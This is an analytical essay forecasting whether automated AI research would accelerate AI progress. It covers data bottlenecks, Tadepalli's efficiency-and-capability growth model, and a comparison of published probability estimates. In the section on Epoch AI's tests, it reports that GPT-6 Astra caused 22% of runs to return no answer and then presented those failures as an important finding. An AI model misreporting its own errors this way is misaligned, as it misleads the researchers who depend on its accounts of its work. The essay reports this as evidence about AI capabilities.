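Prediction error also misses much of what companies now do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same prediction error but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which needs tasks that a computer can score.

People make many AI training tasks by hand. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border company buyout. A data company hires a specialist in such deals to design a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success, and AI companies buy these environments by the thousand. The blogger puts the industry at $10 billion. If AIs that do research have to acquire each new skill this way, the loop can't run faster than experts can write tasks. Peter McIntyre,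 whose company builds environments for testing AI security, told Transformer (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*) that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world" to hire and that rushing the work produces "slop".

AI labour helps most where checking an answer is easier than finding it. An AI can write many mathematics problems and keep those whose answers check out. It can also interview experts and build much of the environment from what they say. It has more trouble where nobody can specify what counts as success. Patel adds that a model which never gets a task right needs expert demonstrations before reinforcement learning can help.

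### Feedback from the world

Some information doesn't exist until somebody tries something and sees what happens, such as which of several drone designs would help an army most or how customers will respond to a new restaurant. AI workers could build simulations, but a simulation contains only what its builders already know or can guess. Extra AI labour doesn't shorten the months that a real trial takes.

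AI research needs less outside feedback than most work does, because a company can see whether its own experiments succeed or fail. A shortage of outside feedback would therefore slow the loop less than it would limit what the AI systems it produces can do in other fields.

### The case that data binds

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the most thorough case that automated AI research would not quickly produce AI that is good at everything. Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it practises. If reinforcement learning generalised widely, companies would not need to pay for so many separate tasks. Mechanize, which sells reinforcement learning environments, describes an engineer spending a week fixing one failure in a leading model.

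Reed argues that for most jobs, the internet contains descriptions of the work but hardly any record of someone doing it. Programming is the main exception, since the text of a program is the work itself. Better sample efficiency can't help a model learn from data that nobody has collected. Patel similarly infers that data drives progress, because open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that competitors can copy data by querying a model but can't easily copy hidden training tricks. Published research and staff who change jobs could also explain the short lag.

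An isolated AI would also have trouble knowing whether it was improving. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming test. If grading is this unreliable in programming, where checking is relatively easy, a data centre full of AI researchers might spend a year raising scores on tests that measure very little.

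### Why a learning algorithm might carry over

Davidson agrees that trained networks generalise badly, but argues that learning algorithms generalise well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, yet the same algorithm, AlphaZero, learned both games. Engineers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, but people can also learn string theory. So AI researchers inside a data centre could use digital tasks to develop a sample-efficient algorithm that could then learn other jobs from about as much data as a person needs.

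To check for transfer, they could develop the algorithm on programming and mathematics, then see whether it learns a video game, an accounting package or a government computer system. They would also have some real tasks to try it on. This is a good answer to Reed's objection that nobody can judge a learning algorithm without varied problems, because digital work already offers many kinds.

The examples are less convincing on sample efficiency. AlphaZero learned games with exact rules and could play itself as many times as needed. The transformer carried over to robots, but robots still don't learn quickly. Patel points out that people learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended work with one. Of these examples, only the human learning algorithm both transfers widely and learns from little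 data.

### Whether AI could find one in time

AI would have to find this algorithm while still learning much less efficiently than people. Patel calls this an open question, and Davidson is unsure that training from scratch will ever match human efficiency. Davidson expects some combination of approaches to work: better training, more learning within a single long session, synthetic data and entirely new methods.

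Current AI is weak at the most relevant kind of research. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, gave 13 leading models 45 AI research tasks and measured how far each closed the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 29.7% overall. On pre-training tasks, which concern how a model first learns from data, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Scores are low partly because the best possible score can be zero error, which nobody can reach. The tasks also allow at most 12 hours on one leading chip. Models are improving quickly, though. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9% overall.

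AI systems that do research may also get worse at it when they invent new methods. They learn today's methods from millions of human-written posts and billions of lines of code. When they invent a replacement for the transformer, no such material will exist for it, and they could fall back below human level at working with it. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax". AI can write practice material for each new method, but that takes computing power away from research. A reader of Forethought's article went further, suggesting that acceleration may be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because good judgement about experiments has to keep up with a changing field.

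Data quality poses a similar problem. Companies now improve it largely by drawing on human experts and things humans have built. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to construct better examples itself. Davidson thinks this is possible, since people already write tasks whose solutions they can check but couldn't produce. He expects it to be harder, though.

He argues that both problems slow the loop but don't stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same factor. If two successive steps would have taken four months and one month, they might now take six months and a month and a half, so the second would still be four times as fast as the first. He would be surprised if data made the explosion take more than twice as long.

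This conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. At r = 1.2, a handicap that grew by more than about 12% with each doubling of software would end the acceleration. That could happen if each new method were further than the last from anything people had written about. The handicap could also shrink, as Davidson expects, once AI learns efficiently enough to master new methods from a few papers.

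The estimate of r may also need correcting for data. AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and this growing supply may account for some of the progress credited to researchers. As with the correction for larger training runs, if a quarter of past progress came from buying more human expertise, an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, unless AI could provide a growing substitute. The correction matters more for estimates based on language models than for Forethought's starting value, which comes from image recognition, where most systems learned from the same standard set of pictures.

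Davidson also considers a possibility that favours acceleration. Data may already have been getting harder to improve as it approaches the level of human experts, which would have slowed past growth. Progress beyond the human level might not face this difficulty, in which case r would be higher than the record suggests. He thinks this is less likely than a single slowdown.

### Data could stop the loop from starting

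A sceptic who accepts all of this can still argue that AI will never get as far as inventing a new algorithm, because it lacks the data to master AI research. Reed told Transformer that the work involves many skills people learn on the job, such as choosing experiments and running enormous computing clusters, and that much of this knowledge exists only in their heads. Recording it would take months, the first attempt would probably fail, and such delays could add several years.

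Davidson finds a data shortage plausible. There is plenty of data on programming but little that shows good research judgement, and if reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, companies may need to build training tasks for almost every part of AI research. He argues that AI companies are unusually well placed to build these tasks because they employ the experts, own the records and can see exactly where the AI fails. AI also doesn't need to be good at every task to match a company's human researchers overall, since speed and numbers can make up for weaknesses at some tasks.

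A shortage of data seems more likely to delay the loop than to prevent it for good. A delay makes full automation by a given date less likely, but has less effect on the chance of acceleration once automation arrives. It would still lower that chance somewhat if people had used up more of the easy improvements by then, because r would be lower.

### A loop confined to narrow skills

Reed's main argument is compatible with an accelerating loop. AI could get better and better at making AI more efficient while improving slowly at running a company or treating patients. Cunningham and colleagues consider acceleration in such narrow skills more likely in the near term than acceleration in broad ones. In their model, broad capabilities accelerate only if

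strength of the loop + change in pass-through > 1

The second term is the percentage change in efficiency's effect on broad capabilities when efficiency rises by 1%. Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, but each 1% gain in efficiency reduces that effect by 0.3%. Efficiency growth accelerates because 1.2 is above 1, but progress in broad capabilities slows because the total, 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, is below 1. This slowdown counts as a halt only if the forecast is about broad capabilities.

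The narrow phase might not last long. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in every job. A sample-efficient algorithm could learn a lot from that. Businesses may refuse to share data that gives them an advantage, though Davidson expects many to accept deals under which only they can use the resulting AI. He guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Reed expects much slower progress, with each industry's data arriving only as companies use AI there.

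### What should change a forecaster's estimate

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, lists data among several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Measurements of sample efficiency, meaning how much data a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance, would help most. If companies reported that this amount was falling tenfold a year with no increase in computing power, the estimated probability of a data bottleneck should drop a lot. It should rise if the amount barely changed while prices and benchmark scores kept improving.

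Another test would be to give an AI a single paper describing a research method invented after its training data ended. If the AI used the new method about as well as familiar ones, the paradigm tax would be small. Rapid gains on the pre-training tasks in RSI Bench would suggest that AI can work on the learning algorithm itself. Gains only in the other areas would fit the sceptics' view.

Reed's view would be weakened if training on mathematics and programming improved unrelated work without new training tasks for that work, or if AI-made environments trained models as well as those built by experts. A widening gap between automated scores and the judgements of people who use the results would support it. Spending on data is harder to interpret, since companies might buy more either because they are running short or because data has become a better investment. Progress per dollar spent on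 data would be more informative.

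## Research tasks that AI cannot yet do

Since little training data shows good research judgement, people may keep doing some parts of AI research after AI has taken over the rest. How much this slows the feedback loop depends on whether the two kinds of work are complements, meaning that more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

Suppose researchers spend nine weeks of a ten-week project writing code and running experiments, and one week deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI does the nine weeks' work instantly, the project takes one week and research is ten times faster. Making the AI a thousand times more efficient then doesn't speed up research any further. But if AI learns to do half of the remaining week's work, the project takes half a week, and research is twenty times faster than it was originally.

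Under Amdahl's law, automating half the work at most doubles the speed, while automating 99% multiplies it by up to a hundred, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. Research is somewhat more flexible than this. A team with very cheap experiments can try ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one is best, so plentiful AI labour can partly replace human judgement.

### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

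In 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI is already improving itself, but with too much friction for an explosion. An explosion requires a closed loop that loses no efficiency as it runs and in which each new model brings bigger improvements than the last. Lambert expects friction to prevent all three conditions from being met, and thinks progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect.

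Lambert's first reason is that AI can automate only narrow research. Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's prediction error, but people don't always find a model with a lower error more useful. The best researchers combine many ideas and improve many measures at once. Lambert reckons that over 90% of the difficulty of fine-tuning a model well lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at anything else. He also remembers that people were excited during his PhD about AutoML, software that searches for good model designs automatically, but it never changed how he worked. *State of play of AI progress*, an earlier Interconnects essay, gives an example from Tülu 3, a project he worked on, where a small synthetic dataset meant to teach a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky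 find, and doubts that an agent optimising a fixed score would have made it.

Lambert also expects each extra agent to add less than the one before. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and somebody has to direct them. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people can use 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think up 300 tasks a day. People will also keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips, though Lambert thinks this will slow progress only slightly.

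Similarity between AI copies could matter a lot because it affects λ, the exponent in the growth equation that captures duplicated work. Since r equals λ/β, an r of 1.2 measured on human researchers would fall to 0.96 if duplication among AI copies made λ 20% lower. Historical data on human researchers can't reveal this effect. A company could try to reduce the duplication by varying its agents' instructions or training, but it is hard to predict how well that would work.

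The argument about managing agents is weaker, because AI might learn to manage them too. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same trouble, but gives little reason why they would stay as limited as people are. A reader who thinks an explosion is likely made a related objection to Lambert's earlier Interconnects essay, which criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds up enormously. According to this reader, *AI 2027* assumes that superhuman programmers would speed up research only about fivefold (the reader would guess threefold). A 25-fold speedup would require AI that is better than people at the whole job, including the messy parts, and the scenario assumes that getting there from superhuman programmers would take people about five years of research without AI help. The disagreement is therefore more about how long the last tasks would take to automate than about what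 would happen afterwards.

Lambert doesn't say what would grow linearly. If efficiency grows linearly, the loop has halted, because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. But linear growth on a benchmark index could still mean exponential growth in efficiency, as it can with chess ratings.

### What models still do badly

Some of Lambert's claims can be checked against tests of current models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and an editor would have rejected or revised all of their work.

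The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. By contrast, the team had to drop a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time.

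In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

The criteria that AI didn't meet in the first round may be the hardest, so the 65% doesn't mean that AI was about two-thirds of the way to doing the work. But Epoch AI now partly automates the chart-making that it dropped from the test, so a list of tasks AI can't do needs regular updating.

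Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested more directly whether AI can produce new ideas in AI research. They asked agents to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper that introduced it. Their best attempt achieved 15% of that method's gains, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. However, the test covered only one method, which Owen and Bye could choose because it had already worked. Most human researchers would probably also fail to match a recent success when asked to.

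Adding more agents doesn't seem to fix the shortage of ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked for twelve weeks, wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. People chose the topics and budgets but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, and in the first laboratory 20 of 62 publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But they produced few new ideas, and *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that they still needed human guidance. This is roughly what Lambert would predict. However, about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a more varied group.

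### Why capability and efficiency can't replace each other

These tests show which tasks AI cannot yet do, but a forecaster also needs to know how quickly people's share of the work must shrink for the loop to accelerate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI published in October 2026, expresses this requirement as two conditions.

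Tadepalli objects that the standard growth equation treats researchers as interchangeable. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research output a unit of computing power produces on the tasks AI can do. Doing the same task better counts as a gain in efficiency, though most people would call it a gain in capability. Tadepalli holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed. If AI labour is scarce, people may still do some tasks that AI can do.

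The amount of research then depends on capability, the supply of AI labour and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Below 1, σ makes the tasks complements. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the formula gives these levels of research output, relative to what the human staff would produce alone:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10× human labour | 100× | 1,000× | Unlimited |
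| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

Large gains in output require both more AI labour and a larger share of tasks that AI can do. If AI can do only half the tasks, a hundred times more AI labour raises output from 4.3 to 5.8 times its original level. The tasks that only humans can do limit output, even though all the researchers have moved to them. If AI labour is only ten times human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% doesn't increase output, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. Total labour is 11 times the original, and output can't grow by more than that factor.

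### The two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli assumes that both quantities improve steadily with the level of AI technology, A:

human-only share of tasks = 1 − α = A^(−μ)

efficiency = c · A^η

Here α is capability and c is a constant. When A rises by 1%, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%, and efficiency rises by η%. With a fixed stock of chips, AI labour therefore grows in proportion to A^η.

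Even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output above a ceiling set by the human-only tasks. With L human researchers, the ceiling is

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)) = L · A^(μ/(1−σ))

Research output eventually grows at the slower of the two rates. In the growth equation, λ again captures duplicated work and β how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI labour is the scarcer input, substituting gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λη − β)

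and if the human tasks are the tighter limit, it gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λμ/(1−σ) − β)

Growth accelerates only if both exponents are positive. Dividing each by β turns this into two conditions on returns:

r_E = λη/β > 1

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

When cumulative research effort doubles, AI labour doubles r_E times (the efficiency returns) and the human-task ceiling doubles r_C times (the capability returns). The closer σ is to 1, the more easily automated work replaces human work, and the larger r_C becomes for a given μ.

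If r_E is above 1 but r_C is below 1, AI rapidly improves at its own tasks while the tasks left to humans take up a growing share of the effort. If r_C is above 1 but r_E is below 1, AI can do a growing share of the research but has too little labour for it. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run.

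In this model, the loop can accelerate even though the share of research that only humans can do never reaches zero, as long as that share keeps shrinking fast enough. An employee's report that AI still can't do some part of the job is therefore evidence of a halt only if that part has also stopped shrinking.

If automation instead stalls at some value of α, the formula implies that a 1% increase in AI labour can raise research output by at most α%, whatever the value of σ. The loop can then accelerate only if r_E × α is above 1. AI would have to do more than 93% of the tasks if r_E is 1.07, more than 83% if it is 1.2, and more than half if it is 2.

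Even then, the acceleration is temporary. If r_E is 2, σ is 0.61 and AI can never do more than 90% of tasks, the acceleration ends once AI labour reaches about 280 times human labour. With a limit of 99% of tasks, it ends at about 130,000 times human labour. A large explosion could therefore still happen if a few tasks always require humans, provided that efficiency returns are well above 1.

### Measuring the efficiency returns

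If research effort and technology have both grown steadily, r_E equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, the same division that gives r. Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency growth. The rates below are continuous annual rates, so 0.69 means one doubling a year.

| Estimate | Annual rate | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 |
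| Computing power to train a language model to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Language-model algorithms whose benefit doesn't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Computing power to train an image-recognition model to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1/6 |

The first estimate gets half the weight because it comes closest to what the model needs, the cost of running AI at a given level of performance. It relies on a small set of open models, which is why Tadepalli adds the others. The weighted average is 0.92, or one doubling about every nine months. For research effort, Tadepalli uses staff growth at OpenAI and other AI labs since the release of ChatGPT, at 0.86 a year. Dividing gives

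r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

How close this is to the threshold depends heavily on the weights. Using the price estimate alone gives 1.36, and weighting all four equally gives 0.92. The choice of denominator matters even more, because using the growth in research and engineering staff across the whole sector, only about 23% a year, would put r_E above 4. The data also cover different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the prices run from April 2024 to November 2025.

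### Measuring the capability returns

Nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research or a record of when AI became able to do each one. Epoch AI has made a first attempt, which rates more than sixty tasks from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates them. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories, weighted by staff time, but has published only the totals.

Tadepalli instead infers the automated share from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. On METR's mostly software-related tasks, the leading models' horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which a company with a fixed number of chips couldn't keep enlarging.

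Turning a longer horizon into a larger share of work requires knowing how much research time goes into tasks of each length. Tadepalli assumes a Pareto distribution above four hours. This means that each time the length doubles, the share of work in still longer tasks falls by the same factor:

share of work in tasks longer than T ∝ T^(−k)

The estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Software progress alone would then remove about 69% of that work each year. In symbols, if s is software's share of horizon growth, g_h the growth rate of the horizon and g_R that of research effort,

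r_C = k · s · g_h / ((1−σ) · g_R)

With k = 1.31, s = 0.46, g_h = 1.93, σ = 0.61 and g_R = 0.86, people's share of the work is shrinking about 3.45 times as fast as acceleration requires, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

No estimate of σ exists for tasks within AI research, so Tadepalli takes 0.61 from GATE, an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy, and considers values from 0 to 0.83.

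### What 49% of simulated draws means

Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times and counted how often each condition held.

| Result | Share of draws |
| --- | --- |
| Both conditions hold, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. The median capability return was 2.01, well below the point estimate of 3.45, because the ranges for k and σ extend further below their central values than above them.

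The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is growing. In Tadepalli's distribution, efficiency takes more than about 13 months to double in the slowest fifth of draws, and progress accelerates in 0% of them. In the fastest fifth, efficiency doubles in less than about six and a half months, and progress accelerates in 85% of draws. Efficiency always grows faster than research effort in that fifth, so the tasks left to humans are the only reason progress fails to accelerate in the other 15%.

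By comparison, learning the exact growth rate of research effort would remove 11% of the uncertainty, while learning any one of the four inputs that affect only the capability condition would remove 2% or less. This makes the human-task bottleneck look unimportant, but only if METR's tasks are a good guide to AI research.

The 49% figure is the share of draws from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, and other reasonable distributions would give different shares. Tadepalli says explicitly that the figure is not the probability of an explosion.

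The model's largest omission is computing power for experiments. It includes only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, so they never have to wait for an experiment. One of Tadepalli's alternative figures for research effort, which counts experimental computing power as about two-thirds of research input, gives some idea of how much this matters. It raises the growth of research effort from 0.86 to 1.15 and lowers r_E to 0.80. If every draw used that figure, the efficiency condition would hold in about 29% of them, so both conditions could hold together in at most that share.

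Even that calculation assumes that better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as fast as it reduces the compute needed for AI labour. If useful experiments keep needing the same amount of compute, only the labour third of research input feeds back into the loop. The central value of r_E would then be about 0.27, and almost no draws would accelerate. A forecaster who starts from 49% should therefore adjust it, possibly by a very large amount, to account for experimental compute.

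The model also leaves out training compute. In the model, a better algorithm immediately raises capability and efficiency, but a real company first has to train a new AI system on chips that could otherwise run AI researchers or experiments.

Other omissions could make 49% too low. If AI became able to do every research task, the capability condition would no longer matter, and the share of draws that accelerate would rise to 56%, the share in which the efficiency condition holds. AI could also become much better than any person at choosing research directions. That would be an efficiency gain in the model, but it wouldn't show up in the falling price of a fixed score on science questions.

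### Whether the returns stay constant

The conditions describe what happens as technology improves without limit, so they rely on μ, η and β staying constant. For capability, this means each doubling of the time horizon must automate the same fraction of the remaining work, however long the tasks become.

The estimate of k rises when the fit starts at longer tasks, whereas it would stay about the same if task lengths followed a Pareto distribution. Fitting METR's tasks from one hour upwards gives 0.52, from two hours 0.73, and from four hours 1.31. Estimates using tasks from a separate study of open-source programmers rise in the same way, from 0.86 to 1.25 to 1.87. METR's two-hour and four-hour estimates rest on only 19 and 15 tasks, so chance could explain some of the difference.

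The capability returns are proportional to k and also depend on σ. With the other inputs at their central values:

| k | r_C at σ = 0 | at σ = 0.5 | at σ = 0.61 | at σ = 0.83 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.52 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.73 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 1.31 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| 1.87 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 11.3 |

The Pareto assumption is doubtful, but replacing it with a lower constant k usually doesn't change the answer, because the condition fails only when k is low and research needs its tasks in nearly fixed proportions.

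The way researchers collected the data could explain why the estimates rise. If the rise is real, it favors acceleration, because each doubling of the horizon would automate a larger fraction of the remaining tasks. But the longest task in the METR sample took 18.5 hours, and the programmers were asked to contribute tasks of two hours or less. Leaving out the longest tasks makes the distribution of task lengths fall too steeply. Real research projects can take months, so the true k may well be lower than 1.31.

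METR's tasks are also tidier than real research. They have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and on average they have only 3.2 of the sixteen features that METR lists as making work messy. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, but Epoch AI's tests suggest that some of the difficulty comes from judgement rather than length. Because r_C depends on how fast the horizon grows and not on how long it is, a shorter horizon on messy research would not by itself break the condition. If other inputs stay at their central values, the condition still holds as long as AI's horizon on messy research grows at least 29% as fast as it does on METR's tasks. It fails if AI hardly improves at some kind of judgement.

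Constant returns are harder to defend for efficiency, because r_E starts so close to the threshold. Forethought expects returns to fall by about 0.17 for each order of magnitude of improvement as software approaches its limits. At that rate, an r_E of 1.07 would drop below 1 before software became three times as efficient. r_E would have to start above about 1.5 for acceleration to last through three orders of magnitude, and it does so in only about a fifth of Tadepalli's draws. This comparison is rough, because Forethought's r also counts gains in capability. Many of the draws that count as explosions would therefore be brief accelerations if returns diminish as Forethought expects.

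## Why several estimates come out near one half

Tadepalli's 49% is one of several published figures near one half, each for a different event and under different conditions.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains the roughly even odds for the software loop. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made his own estimate of 50% at around the same time. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the path from AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually every intellectual task). METR (2025) ran a small forecasting study with the Forecasting Research Institute. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is the source of the "40–60%" that 80,000 Hours reports.

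| Source | Probability | Event | Conditions | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought, March 2025 | about 50% | The software loop alone makes AI progress accelerate | AI does all the research; no human obstacles such as regulation | Judgement, based on estimates of r |
| The same | about 75% | Software and chip design together make it accelerate | AI also designs the chips | The same |
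| The same | about 90% | Software, chip design and chip production together make it accelerate | AI and robots also make the chips | The same |
| Greenblatt, early 2025 | about 50% | Effective compute grows more than 500-fold above trend | Software progress alone would be enough | Growth rates and judgement |
| Forethought, April 2025 | 10–40% | Effective training compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year | No extra hardware | Judgement, allowing for compute bottlenecks |
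| Forethought, August 2025 | about 60% | At least three years of AI progress in one | Full automation; chips fixed; no pauses by humans | Simulation |
| The same | about 20% | At least ten years of AI progress in one | The same | The same |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, October 2026 | 49% of draws | Growth keeps accelerating without limit | Chips and human staff fixed; experiments need no compute | Simulation |
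| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | 30% | Superintelligence within one year of fully automated coding | Chips can grow | Simulation (26%), then judgement |
| The same | 60% | Superintelligence within three years of fully automated coding | The same | Simulation (43%), then judgement |
| METR, August 2025 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years, before 2029 | None; growth in chips counts | Median forecasts |
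| AI Impacts, October 2023 | median answer "41–60%" | The argument that technology could advance ten times faster within five years is broadly correct | AI does nearly all research and development | Survey |

Forethought gives a 50% chance that progress accelerates, even if the acceleration ends soon afterwards. Greenblatt gives the same chance to an event that requires a gain he equates with more than five years of algorithmic progress, so his forecast is considerably more optimistic.

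Forethought's later estimates are easier to compare with one another, because five orders of magnitude is about five years of progress at the recent rate. Before rounding, the simulation gave a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year and an 18% chance of ten. A rough interpolation gives about 40% for five, the top of the range Davidson gave in April. The lower values in his range allow for a hard limit from computing power, which the simulation excludes by setting ρ to 0.

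### The survey behind "40–60%"

80,000 Hours takes its figure from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Katja Grace and colleagues report the AI Impacts survey of October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published in leading machine-learning conferences and journals. About 15% of them (2,778 people) replied, and 299 answered the question about an intelligence explosion.

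Respondents said how likely they found this argument to be "broadly correct": if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and in less than five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports an earlier survey, from 2016, that also included a question about this argument.

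| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

"40–60%" is one of five answers on a survey form, and it contains the median. It is not the range of expert opinion, since only 24% of respondents chose it in 2023, while 47% thought the argument unlikely to be correct and 29% thought it likely. If the answers were evenly spread within each bracket, the median would be about 43%.

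The share of researchers who gave the argument at least about an even chance of being correct barely changed over seven years. It was 50% in 2016, 54% in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and 53% in 2023. AI changed greatly over that period, so the answers may reflect researchers' general attitudes more than a close reading of the evidence. The AI Futures Project doubts that most experts have thought much about forecasting advanced AI. It points out that the median date in the same 2023 survey was 2047 when the question was about AI doing every task, but 2116 when it was about every occupation.

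The question also covers all technology, and it doesn't hold the supply of chips fixed. Other respondents gave a median probability of 20% that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of AI that beats human workers at every task, and 80% that it would do so within thirty years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concludes that the median respondent did not expect a rapid acceleration but gave it substantial credence, which is a fairer description than "40–60%".

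### What METR's forecasters expected

METR's pilot study asked about an event closer to Forethought's. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. METR asked them for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

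The medians, 20% and 8%, are much lower than Forethought's 60%, but the forecasters had to allow for the chance that AI would not automate research in time. They also had to consider two years of rapid growth instead of one. On the other hand, growth in computing power counted towards the total.

METR then asked for the same probability under various assumptions. If AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought the acceleration more likely than not, although some superforecasters were much more sceptical. This last forecast is the most comparable with the others in the table.

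A forecaster can consistently hold both views. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that AI becomes able to replace researchers in time, a 55% chance of threefold acceleration if it does, and 5% if it does not. Her unconditional probability is then 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 20%. Because the study included only eight experts, it is better evidence of why forecasts differ than of what the probability is.

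### Why an r near 1 gives a probability near one half

For the software loop, Forethought's 50% is mostly a judgement about whether r exceeds 1. Its March research had put r on fixed chips between 0.5 and 2. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the probability of acceleration is

P(r > 1) = ln(high) / ln(high/low)

A range of 0.5 to 2 gives a probability of ln 2 / ln 4, or exactly 50%. The August range of 0.4 to 3.6 gives ln 3.6 / ln 9, or 58%.

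The logarithmic scale makes sense because r is the product of several uncertain factors, so an estimate of it is about as likely to be double the true value as half of it. But the choice of scale affects the result, since an even spread on an ordinary scale would give 67% for the March range and 81% for the August one.

On the logarithmic scale, the probability depends on the median and on how wide the range is:

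| Median r | Range a factor of 2 either way | A factor of 3 | A factor of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 13% | 27% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 34% | 40% | 45% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 63% | 58% | 54% |
| 1.7 | 88% | 74% | 62% |

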